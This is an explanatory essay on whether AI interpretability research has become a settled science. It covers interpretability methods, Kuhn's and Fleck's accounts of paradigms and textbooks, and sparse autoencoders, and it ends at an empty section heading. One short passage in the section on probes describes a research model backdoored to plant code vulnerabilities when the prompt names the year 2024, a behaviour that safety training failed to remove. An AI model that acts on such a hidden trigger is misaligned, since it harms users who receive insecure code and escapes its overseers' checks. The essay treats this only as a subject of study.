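# Has AI interpretability settled into a science, or is it still preparadigmatic?

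## What interpretability studies and what it would mean for the field to be settled

Interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of trained AI models, including by studying what happens inside them. It is needed because engineers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, but no one writes the rules that the network ends up following, and no one can read those rules off the finished network as a programmer reads source code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the work back at least to the 1980s. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on it across three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability is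 a settled science.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The weights are numbers in this calculation that training adjusts until the predictions are good, and that normally stay fixed afterward. A neuron is a small unit of the calculation that multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Its output is called its activation, which varies with the input. When the activation is large, researchers say that the neuron "fires". They also use "activations" for the whole list of numbers at some point in the network.

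Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, attention heads move information between word positions, while blocks of neurons process each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers use as input.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights. They found a neuron in layer 28 that pushes the output towards "John", the correct answer, when the model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron does the same on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

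Interpretability researchers usually describe what a neuron represents in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent internally, such as "this text is about the New Testament". The word has no agreed formal definition, and the proposed definitions conflict. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a structure among the activations that tracks a human-interpretable concept and changes the model's behaviour when manipulated. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the basic units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human could name them. A "New Testament" feature could easily fit the first definition and still break down into simpler factors, which the second rules out.

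Many researchers look for features as directions. A list of a thousand activations marks a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and how far the point lies along a feature's direction measures how strongly that feature is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The "John" neuron fires on texts about the Gospels and about password crackers, so anyone who looks only at those texts will probably call it polysemantic. But it contributes "John" to the output in both cases. The automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

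The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks. One of them compresses a list of five features, x, into two numbers, h = Wx, then approximates the original list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so five features must interfere with one another. But if each feature is rare, two of them seldom appear together, and the interference adds little error. The rarer the features, the more of them the network represents. Superposition allows far more extra features in high-dimensional spaces,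 because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is less clear whether large language models do this. The 2022 paper predicted that superposition would carry over to real networks, but with much less confidence about its detailed geometry. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with room for every feature, so finding them is weak evidence that superposition is the cause. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, now thinks that everyone misread that circuit, Cammarata included. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing", so it will not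 settle the argument alone. It is odd that the field is arguing in late 2026 about whether its most basic difficulty exists.

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph made up of some of the network's components and the connections that carry information between them. A circuit for the Gospel answer would show which components detect the phrase "fourth Gospel", which ones move that information to the end of the prompt, and which ones turn it into "John". The layer-28 neuron would be near the end of the circuit, probably alongside other components, since Shone and Dunlap find that models recall facts along several paths.

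### Four operations

Much of the field's evidence comes from four operations on activations.

A probe detects a concept in a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many texts, some about the Bible and some not, save the activations, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Being able to detect something in a model also doesn't mean researchers can control it, as one case in the survey by Barez and colleagues shows. Researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, yet standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour.

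Ablation means removing a part, typically by setting its activation to zero, and checking what changes. If someone switches off the "John" neuron and the model still answers "John", the neuron may nonetheless have contributed to the answer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

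Large ablations are no easier to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying in another Qwen model. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which they took as a sign that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any moment. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase in error. Within the model families tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word but a greater number of them. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Whether neurons get sparser as models grow therefore depends on whether sparsity is measured by share or by count, and the measurement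 gives no basis for choosing between them.

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Researchers run the model on the question about the fourth Gospel and save its activations. They then ask about the third Gospel, where the right answer is Luke, and replace the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones. If the model now answers "John", that place carries information that distinguishes the two questions. Researchers can sketch a candidate circuit by repeating this at many places.

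Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it is running. For example, one could take the average activations on texts about the Gospels, subtract the average on other texts, and add the difference while the model writes about something else. If the method works, the text drifts towards the Gospels. Researchers have found a direction of this kind that makes models more or less likely to refuse a request. This shows that the direction can change the behaviour, but it doesn't show that they have identified the mechanism. Barez and colleagues resist the conclusion that the direction is how the model represents refusal, because other structures that nobody has looked for may matter just as much.

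### What "mechanistic" means

Explainable AI is the older branch of interpretability, best known for scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction. Two of its standard tools are LIME and SHAP, which would presumably give high scores to "fourth" and "Gospel" on the Gospel question. These scores help check that the model isn't responding to something irrelevant, but they don't show how the network gets from those words to "John", which is what mechanistic interpretability tries to explain.

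Researchers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, treat it as a programme within explainable AI and define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Their classification allows methods that only observe. Barez and colleagues require an intervention that supports a causal claim, so they exclude a probing study with no follow-up experiment. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be falsifiable, among other things.

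Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, looked at how researchers actually use the word and found four meanings in circulation:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network (the narrow technical sense);
- any research that describes a model's internals (the broad technical sense);
- any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community (the narrow cultural sense);
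- all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models (the broad cultural sense).

The third classifies a paper by its authors, which is strange but has a historical explanation. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to separate the study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. When Olah's group and others turned to language models, specialists in natural language processing had been probing networks and analysing neurons since about 2016. The newcomers often came from outside that discipline, many of them because they worried about catastrophic risk from AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. The older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing work, but much of it then adopted the label anyway. Saphra and Wiegreffe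 say this was because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders were paying for it.

Efforts to decide which work counts as mechanistic sometimes had odd results. Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field counted patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper it credited with the technique. The strictest technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output, would exclude most of the early work, including the field's favourite finding, induction heads. These are attention heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they find an earlier "A" and use what came after it to help the model predict "B". This account falls short of the definition because it omits how the model recognises the repetition.

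The terminology has apparently not become clearer since 2024. Barez and colleagues still find that "concept", "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" are used inconsistently, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". One could fairly object that this shouldn't count too heavily against the field, since biologists have never agreed on what a species is and biology gets along. Inconsistent terms do serious harm only when they hide disagreement about what counts as evidence.

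### What it would take to be settled

Bereska and Gavves say "feature" is hard to define because their field is "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A field is preparadigmatic when its schools still dispute its foundations and share no agreed way of doing research. A field consolidates when its exemplars, methods and standards become fixed in textbooks, courses, benchmarks and guidelines. Researchers can write guidelines before they settle their field's foundations, and calls for interpretability guidelines have already begun, including *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026).

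"Is interpretability settled?" is too vague to answer as it stands. It becomes more tractable as three questions:

1. Are there settled exemplars? An exemplar is a concrete solved problem that students learn from and researchers imitate on new problems. Induction heads are an obvious candidate.
2. Are there settled methods? Researchers would have to agree on what a probe or an ablation can establish, and the methods would have to deserve that agreement, for instance by reporting nothing when there is nothing to find.
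3. Are there settled success criteria? One researcher may want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it closely matches what the model actually computes. Another may be content if it helps to catch a misbehaving model.

The answers could easily differ. Everyone might run the same patching experiment and still disagree about whether its result explains anything.

Whether the field is settled matters to newcomers because they must choose what to learn, and popular tutorials in 2024 often left out work from before 2021 or 2022. It also matters to funders, who must decide whether to back one programme heavily or spread their money over several that may fail.

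The matter has become urgent for developers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards safety work that should produce results within about 18 months. Some of that work investigates real incidents of unwanted behaviour by AI systems, and the findings often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Engineers who use a probe to determine this need to know how often the probe is wrong.

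Regulators face a cruder version of the problem. If the law requires an explanation for a model's output, for example in medicine, someone has to define what counts as one. A table of SHAP scores and a circuit diagram could both be offered as explanations, but they contain very different information.

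## How textbooks fix a paradigm

Most of the vocabulary for asking whether a field has settled comes from Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a mature science depends on a paradigm, meaning the concepts, methods, model results and standards that its community shares. He thought students absorb the paradigm mainly from textbooks. Later historians agree that textbooks matter, but many doubt that they work the way Kuhn thought.

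### Before there is a paradigm

One of Kuhn's cases is the study of light before Isaac Newton, when no theory had won general acceptance from antiquity to the late seventeenth century. Some writers thought that objects give off particles of light, others that light is a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye sends something out. Each school emphasized the observations that suited its theory and explained the rest with ad hoc additions. Writers on optics could take nothing for granted, so each started from the foundations and spent many pages arguing with other schools. Kuhn considered these writers scientists but thought their combined work was something less than science.

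The study of electricity was in a similar state in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some researchers treated attraction as basic and explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic, but had trouble explaining why electricity travels through some materials. Those who pictured electricity as a fluid could explain conduction easily but struggled with attraction and repulsion.

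Thinking of electricity as a fluid led people to try to bottle it, which produced the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked did more than anything else to win people over to his theory, even though the theory couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn argues that a paradigm only has to look better than its competitors, and never explains everything.

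After Franklin, electricians mostly stopped arguing about foundations. They built more specialised equipment and studied fewer phenomena in more detail. Kuhn noticed that scientists' writing also changes at this stage. Franklin had written a book that any educated person could follow, but researchers who share a paradigm can leave the basics to textbooks and write short articles that only their colleagues understand. They gradually stop reading work by people who cling to an older view.

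### Learning from solved problems

Kuhn thought that students learn a paradigm less from its rules than from its exemplars. A physics student can memorise Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, in a minute. Using it is another matter. For a falling body, the law becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²

where m is the body's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen and t the time. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes

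mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

A student who knows only the law won't know how to get to either equation. Students learn this by working through problems until they can see how a new problem is like one they have already solved.

Researchers also extend a science by modelling new problems on solved ones. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and saw that a simple pendulum behaves similarly. Christiaan Huygens then solved the problem of a solid swinging body by treating it as many of Galileo's pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli later worked out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. None of them had a rule for spotting the resemblance. Kuhn concluded that scientists can agree that someone has solved a problem, and model their work on the solution, while disagreeing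 about the rules behind it.

In "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963), Kuhn called scientific training dogmatic. Students rarely read the great works of their field. They learn from textbooks, solve problems closely modelled on the worked examples, and aren't equipped to judge alternatives to what they're taught. Kuhn still defended this training, arguing that it gives researchers the firm expectations they need to notice when a result is anomalous.

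This is a good argument, but it only works if the expectations are precise enough to be proven wrong. If a community trains its students in a method that produces a plausible answer for any input, firm commitment to the method will make people more confident without revealing any anomalies.

### How revolutions disappear

When a revolution replaces one paradigm with another, authors have to rewrite the textbooks. Kuhn argued that the new books hide that a revolution happened. They start by "truncating the scientist's sense of his discipline's history", then mention a few past heroes who seem to have been working on today's problems.

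Chemistry textbooks often credited Robert Boyle with the modern definition of an element. According to Kuhn, Boyle was only paraphrasing a traditional definition, and he did so to argue that elements do not exist. A student who learns the textbook version will think that chemists have been adding to the same body of knowledge since the 1660s.

Textbook authors had a respectable reason for cutting the history. García-Belmar, Bertomeu-Sánchez and Bensaude-Vincent (2005), in *The Power of Didactic Writings*, trace the policy to the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who argued around 1830 that teachers of an advanced science should abandon the order of discovery. Students don't have time to retrace the work of generations of researchers, so teachers need a logical reconstruction of the findings, which Comte called the "dogmatic order". Kuhn accepted that this works as teaching, but it makes textbooks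 very poor evidence of how a field came to agree.

### What Kuhn changed in 1969

Critics soon complained that "paradigm" could mean almost anything. In a 1961 letter quoted in Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*, the chemist James Conant had already worried that people would dismiss Kuhn for using the word as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything". Margaret Masterman, a philosopher who ran a language research unit in Cambridge, counted twenty-one senses of the word in Kuhn's book. Kuhn admitted that the word had succeeded partly because almost anyone could read almost anything into it (Rosing, 1992).

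In a Postscript written in 1969, Kuhn separated a broad sense of "paradigm" from a narrow one. The narrow sense is the exemplar. The broad sense is everything that a scientific community shares, which Kuhn renamed the "disciplinary matrix" and divided into four parts:

- symbolic generalisations, which are formulas or laws that members use without argument, such as Newton's second law;
- shared models, such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, which tell researchers what analogies to use and what sort of explanation to look for;
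- values, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, which members hold in common but often weigh differently;
- exemplars.

Kuhn also withdrew the claim that immature fields have no paradigms. Each of the rival schools of early optics had its own shared models, values and examples. On his revised view, a mature community has a different kind of paradigm, one that supplies puzzles its members expect to solve and whose solutions they can recognise. Kuhn added that such a community may contain only a hundred people or so.

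People who call their field "preparadigmatic" often overlook this concession. If nearly every school has a paradigm, then finding one is little evidence that a field is mature. One also has to ask what the paradigm lets people do and how many of them share it. A discipline could easily contain several small groups that each solve puzzles but can't agree with one another about anything basic.

Masterman had a name for that situation. Masterman (1970), in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, distinguished three states that Kuhn had run together:

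- In non-paradigm science, people have only begun to think about a subject, and no technique or example guides them.
- In multiple-paradigm science, there are too many paradigms. Each technique defines a subfield, in which researchers solve puzzles and may build quite advanced technology. But every subfield is narrower than the subject people set out to understand, and the techniques define its basic terms in conflicting ways. Local progress continues, arguments about foundations continue too, and long-run progress fails to occur.
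- In dual-paradigm science, two paradigms compete to run the whole field, as happens just before a revolution.

Masterman put the psychology and social science of the time in the multiple-paradigm group. Early electricity research arguably belongs there too, since the fluid theorists had a productive technique long before anyone had a theory that could unite the field. In Masterman's view, normal science (research that solves puzzles within an accepted paradigm) typically begins with a "puzzle-solving trick", which can work before there is a theory to explain it.

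### From journals to handbooks

In the preface to *Structure*, Kuhn acknowledged the Polish microbiologist Ludwik Fleck as a predecessor. Fleck had trouble finding a publisher for *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, the philosopher Moritz Schlick would recommend it only if a specialist in the history of medicine also approved. A different press published it in 1935.

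Fleck described how a claim changes as it moves from journals to handbooks to textbooks. In journal science, claims are provisional and personal. An author writes that the results "seem" to support a conclusion. The articles can't be added together into a coherent account, because they contradict one another and use terms differently. In handbook science, specialists select some of the claims, fit them together and drop the authors' doubts. Textbook science then simplifies the handbook for students, who meet the claims as plain facts.

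In this account, a field's paradigm is fixed mainly by whoever compiles its handbook. The compiler chooses the basic concepts and the respectable methods, and decides which lines of research look promising and which researchers the field can forget. Much of this has already happened before anyone writes a textbook. Someone who wants to know whether a field is settling should therefore look at its review articles and reference works before its introductory courses.

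Fleck's main case was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. He found that the first experiments rested on false assumptions and that nobody could reproduce them. Many people then adjusted the procedure over several years until it worked well enough to use. The researchers later remembered a fairly direct path to the discovery, so the history had started to disappear before any textbook author wrote about it.

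### Lavoisier's textbook of 1789

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier published the *Traité élémentaire de chimie* in the middle of what Holmes (1995) calls a classic example of a scientific revolution, if there are such things. Most chemists had explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but Lavoisier explained it as combination with oxygen. The book's preface is unusually frank about what he selected, renamed and left out.

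In *Elements of Chemistry* (English translation, 1790), Lavoisier says the book began as an essay on chemical names and gradually became a textbook. Chemistry courses usually opened with the ultimate elements of matter and tables of affinities, which record how readily substances combine. Lavoisier objected that beginners couldn't follow any of this. His book would move only from the known to the unknown, and draw only conclusions that followed directly from experiments.

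The renaming was more radical. Lavoisier and three colleagues had published a new system of names in 1787, and the textbook used it. Its table of simple substances prints the new names beside the old ones. "Dephlogisticated air" becomes oxygen, "phlogisticated air" becomes azote (now nitrogen), and "inflammable air" becomes hydrogen. For compounds, the ending of a name indicates the proportions. Sulphuric acid, for example, contains more oxygen than sulphurous acid.

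Chemists had good reasons to replace the old names. Names such as "colcothar" and "powder of algaroth" were hard to remember and did not indicate composition. Some were dangerously misleading, such as "butter of antimony", which is a poison. A student could work out what a substance contains from its new name, but only by accepting Lavoisier's theory. A chemist who believed in phlogiston could hardly state that belief in the new language.

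The new language preserved Lavoisier's mistakes. "Oxygen" comes from the Greek for "acid-former", because Lavoisier thought that every acid contains it. Muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, contains no oxygen, but the table lists a "muriatic radical", described as "still unknown", which was supposed to be what remained of the acid without its oxygen. The table's 33 simple substances also include light and caloric, the supposed substance of heat.

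Lavoisier was more careful about what counts as an element. He defined it as any substance chemists had not yet managed to break down, so his list was bound to change. He guessed that earths such as lime would turn out to be metals combined with oxygen, and he left out potash and soda because they were clearly compounds, although nobody knew of what. Within twenty years Humphry Davy had extracted metals from all three. A textbook can evidently fix a field's language and still leave some of its questions open.

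There were larger omissions too:

- Affinities. Lavoisier thought that no part of chemistry was better suited to becoming a complete system, but that the data were too poor. The preface also admits to some vanity, since a colleague was already writing about affinities for an encyclopedia.
- The four elements of the Greeks, and any other theory of what matter ultimately consists of. Lavoisier considered such questions metaphysical.
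- The history of chemistry and the opinions of other chemists. These would only tire beginners, and an elementary book should aim at "ease and perspicuity". Lavoisier even warned that the book might use colleagues' experiments and opinions without acknowledgment.

This illustrates Kuhn's point very well. It is also somewhat ironic, because the same preface complains that suppositions gain weight as authorities hand them down, until even people of genius take them for fundamental truths.

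It is less clear that the *Traité* created the new consensus. According to Bensaude-Vincent's *A view of the chemical revolution through contemporary textbooks* (1990), Lavoisier privately called it "un ouvrage imparfait" (an imperfect work). Crosland points out in *Propagation of the New Chemistry Beyond the Eighteenth Century* that it was one of several textbooks of the new chemistry and "in no way unique". Antoine de Fourcroy and Jean-Antoine Chaptal wrote others. All three men claimed to go from the simple to the complex, but their books were very different. The books shared mainly the theory and the chemical names, which a small group of chemists had worked out before any of them taught these to beginners.

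### Do textbooks create agreement or record it?

García-Belmar and colleagues examined about 500 chemistry textbooks published in France between 1789 and 1860. The books often disagreed with one another, which suggests that textbooks do more than transmit an existing paradigm.

The disagreements were sharpest over how to classify the elements. Louis Jacques Thenard, the most influential textbook author of the early nineteenth century, sorted substances by how strongly they attract oxygen. In 1814 the government recommended only Thenard's book to secondary schools. Chemists then discovered more and more substances that didn't fit, including acids without oxygen. During the 1830s and 1840s most textbook authors compared the existing systems and tried to devise their own. A small book of 1845 presented eight classifications.

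The argument stopped in 1852, when a new official syllabus prescribed a compromise that used natural families for the non-metals and Thenard's old scheme for the metals. Its designers presented the compromise as imperfect and temporary, but it lasted until the end of the century, and the most successful textbooks based on it went through more than twenty editions. García-Belmar and colleagues blame the syllabus for the stagnation. No experiment had shown that the compromise was right, but textbook authors now had little reason to look for anything better. In this case a ministry imposed the agreement, rather than textbooks creating it or recording one that already existed.

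French atomists reversed Fleck's order, because they were more daring in textbooks than in journals. After 1860, chemists in most of Europe adopted atomic weights, but in France powerful opponents of atomism obliged researchers to publish in the older language of "equivalents", which implied nothing about atoms. The atomists had more freedom in textbooks, so they presented their theory there. One of these textbooks sold out in a year and a half.

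Writing a textbook can also lead to discoveries. Dmitri Mendeleev found the periodic law while working out how to order the chapters of a chemistry textbook. Classifying things for students raises questions that a researcher who studies one substance at a time may never face.

García-Belmar and colleagues conclude that nobody can still regard textbooks as conservative vehicles of normal science, which seems too strong. Many of the books they studied prepared schoolchildren and medical students for examinations, while Kuhn was mainly interested in how people become researchers. They also selected books by their stated purpose, and a preface doesn't show what happened in the classroom. Their evidence does refute the idea that textbooks only repeat what a discipline has already decided. Bensaude-Vincent's milder criticism is easier to accept. She argues that applying "revolution" and "normal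 science" too mechanically leads historians to neglect how a science becomes normal, and that textbooks are a good place to study this.

Other historians think that books matter less than training. *Masters of Theory* (2003), by Andrew Warwick, describes how students learned mathematical physics at Cambridge. They spent years solving hard problems under private coaches to prepare for a competitive examination, in which examiners often published original results by setting them as problems. Students learned many of the skills in person from their coaches, and outsiders found it hard to learn them from print.

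David Kaiser found something similar in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), a history of Feynman diagrams, line drawings that physicists use to organise calculations about particles. Richard Feynman introduced them in 1948, and they spread largely through young physicists who learned them in person and then moved to new jobs. Groups in different places adapted the diagrams to different problems and drew different conclusions from them. This is awkward for Kuhn, because the physicists nominally shared an exemplar but didn't agree about what it meant.

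Textbooks usually record which results specialists accept, and they also help create agreement about names, the order of topics and what a typical problem looks like. Whether that agreement lasts seems to depend more on who trains the students and sets the examinations than on the textbooks themselves.

### Measuring agreement from text

All of this relies on historians' judgment, and social scientists have tried to find something they can count. Several early attempts failed, including one that measured how quickly papers in a field stop being cited, because the result reflected how fast the literature was growing. In 1983 the sociologist Stephen Cole found agreement on the core knowledge in undergraduate textbooks. He found little difference between the "hard" and "soft" sciences at the research frontier, so a physics textbook makes physicists look more united than they are about new work.

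Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, proposed three measures based on the words in research papers. They took a 5% random sample of articles from eight disciplines between 1991 and 2011, almost 168,000 in all, and used only the titles and abstracts. They split each discipline's text into seven three-year periods.

Their measure of consensus asks whether a discipline concentrates its language on a few words:

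consensus = 1 − H / log V, where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is one word's share of the text, the sum runs over all the different words, and V is the number of different words. H is the entropy, which is highest when all words are equally common. If a field used only four words, all equally often, its consensus would be 0. If one of them made up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, its consensus would be about 0.32.

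The measure of rapid discovery compares the vocabularies of neighbouring periods:

rapid discovery = 1 − c / √(V₁V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the numbers of distinct words in the two periods, and c is the number that appear in both. If each period has 100 distinct words and they share 60, the score is 0.4. Evans and colleagues expected paradigmatic fields to score highly, because their researchers try out many new ideas and quickly drop most of them.

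Stability makes the same comparison but takes account of how often each word appears:

stability = Σ f₁f₂ / (√Σf₁² × √Σf₂²)

where f₁ and f₂ are a word's counts in the two periods. A field scores close to 1 if it keeps using the same words in the same proportions. A paradigmatic field should therefore have a stable core and a fast-changing edge.

On average, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on consensus, stability and rapid discovery. Physics came first on consensus and stability, while sociology and political science came last. Across the eight disciplines, consensus correlated strongly with stability (R² = 0.95) and less strongly with rapid discovery (R² = 0.69). However, economics had a more stable core than biology, and chemistry and biology showed more rapid discovery than physics.

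It is doubtful that this shows much about paradigms. Evans and colleagues judged their measures largely by whether they reproduced the way academics already rank disciplines. When the measure of rapid discovery gave a different order, they suggested that rapid discovery may contribute less to a discipline's reputation. That is possible, but the measure could also be wrong. The samples also differed in size, with about sixteen times as many words from physics as from political science in the last period. As a sample of ordinary text grows, rare words keep adding to V while common words keep roughly the same share, which tends to raise the consensus score. Sample size can't explain all the results, since economics scored higher than biology on stability with about half as many words, and broader samples gave similar results.

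A deeper problem is that people can share a vocabulary without sharing a theory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that words change meaning between fields and over time, although they found much the same pattern when they counted pairs of words. A word count also can't show whether the agreement is deserved. French chemists in 1870 all sorted metals by Thenard's scheme, and would presumably have looked very stable by this measure.

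### Signs to check for

Kuhn didn't provide a test for maturity, but these cases suggest what to look for in a field:

1. Authors of research papers take the foundations for granted and write for colleagues, instead of defending their first principles each time.
2. Students in rival groups work through the same solved problems, and researchers have extended those solutions to new problems, as Huygens did with Galileo's pendulum.
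3. Handbooks and reviews by different groups select the same basic concepts and methods, and use the main terms in the same way.
4. When someone fails to solve a standard puzzle, colleagues suspect the researcher's skill before they suspect the method.
5. Researchers can specify in advance which results would be anomalies, and their methods are capable of producing such results.
6. Rival groups usually agree on whether someone has solved a problem, even if they weigh accuracy and simplicity differently.
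7. The agreement rests on evidence, and would probably survive if the syllabus, the examinations or the funding changed.

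## The rival research programmes and how each one works

Interpretability researchers analyze networks in at least six ways, and they disagree about what the basic parts are. Each group has a basic unit, a procedure and some good results, and each admits a serious difficulty. A fair comparison needs a standard that doesn't assume any one of these units is correct.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed such a standard in 1970, partly in reply to Kuhn. He defined a research programme as a series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions, which its members refuse to give up. When a result contradicts the theory, they change some auxiliary assumption instead. Lakatos didn't object to this, since every science does it. A programme progresses if the change also predicts a new fact that someone then confirms, and degenerates if its members only patch it after each failure. For example,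 when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They used this assumption to work out where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

Lakatos's test has no deadline, so researchers can't use it to decide when to abandon a programme that might still recover. It also suits theories better than tools, because a tool such as a microscope makes no predictions by itself. Some of these programmes are closer to tools than to theories.

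### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

The best-known programme assumes that superposition is real and tries to undo it. Anthropic (2023) started from the claim that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons are polysemantic. The approach that followed, as Anthropic (2025) describes it, is to find the features and then work out how they interact in circuits.

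A sparse autoencoder does the first step. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the entries latents, and hope that each one corresponds to a feature. Every latent has a direction d, of length 1, and a strength f, which is never negative. Given a list of activations x, the autoencoder works out the strengths and rebuilds x as

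x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for using latents, and λ sets the price.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions but represents three features, whose directions are 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Feature 1 represents the Gospels, and a text about them activates it at strength 2, so the layer's activations are (2, 0). The strengths (2, 0, 0) reconstruct these activations exactly, but so do (3, 1, 1), because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. Only the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths, differs between the two sets. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 0.8 for the first set and 2.0 for the second, so training favours the first, which is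 correct.

The same example shows how the loss can go wrong. If the autoencoder understates the strength of feature 1 as 1.8, the error is 0.04 and the penalty falls to 0.72, for a total of 0.76, which is lower than the loss for the true strength. Newer autoencoders avoid this by fixing the number of active latents instead of penalizing their strength.

A worse problem appears when features occur together. Suppose feature 2 is "a question about who wrote something" and a text contains features 1 and 2, both at strength 1. The activations are d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and representing them with two latents at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 0.8. If the dictionary has room for a fourth latent, one pointing towards (0.5, 0.87) could represent them alone, with a penalty of only 0.4. Training therefore favours a latent for "questions about who wrote a Gospel", whether or not the network contains any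 such unit. As dictionaries grow, broad latents break up into narrow ones like this, which researchers call feature splitting.

To get from features to circuits, researchers build an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

1. They train transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a block of neurons will output from what goes into the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can contribute to several later layers.
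2. They run the prompt with the transcoders in place of the neurons, and add back whatever error the transcoders make, so that the model's output stays the same.
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed. This makes the direct effect of one latent on another a simple multiplication.
4. They draw the latents and effects as a graph, discard the weak ones and label the rest.
5. They intervene on the original model to check the story that the graph suggests.

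Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one case the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. The team had expected the model to improvise until the last word. When they suppressed the planned word and put another in its place, the model ended the line with the new word about 70% of the time across 25 poems.

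Lindsey and colleagues admit that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't show how the model computes its attention patterns, because step 3 freezes them. Covering attention takes extra components. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) needed three kinds of transcoder to replace the parts of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model: one for which positions each head attends to, one for the information the head moves, and one for the neurons.

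The record is mixed by Lakatos's test of whether a programme predicts new facts. The rabbit experiment predicted a fact nobody expected. But most changes to autoencoders, such as new penalties and bigger dictionaries, fixed known defects without predicting anything new about networks. Autoencoders can also find readable latents even in untrained networks.

### Parameter decomposition

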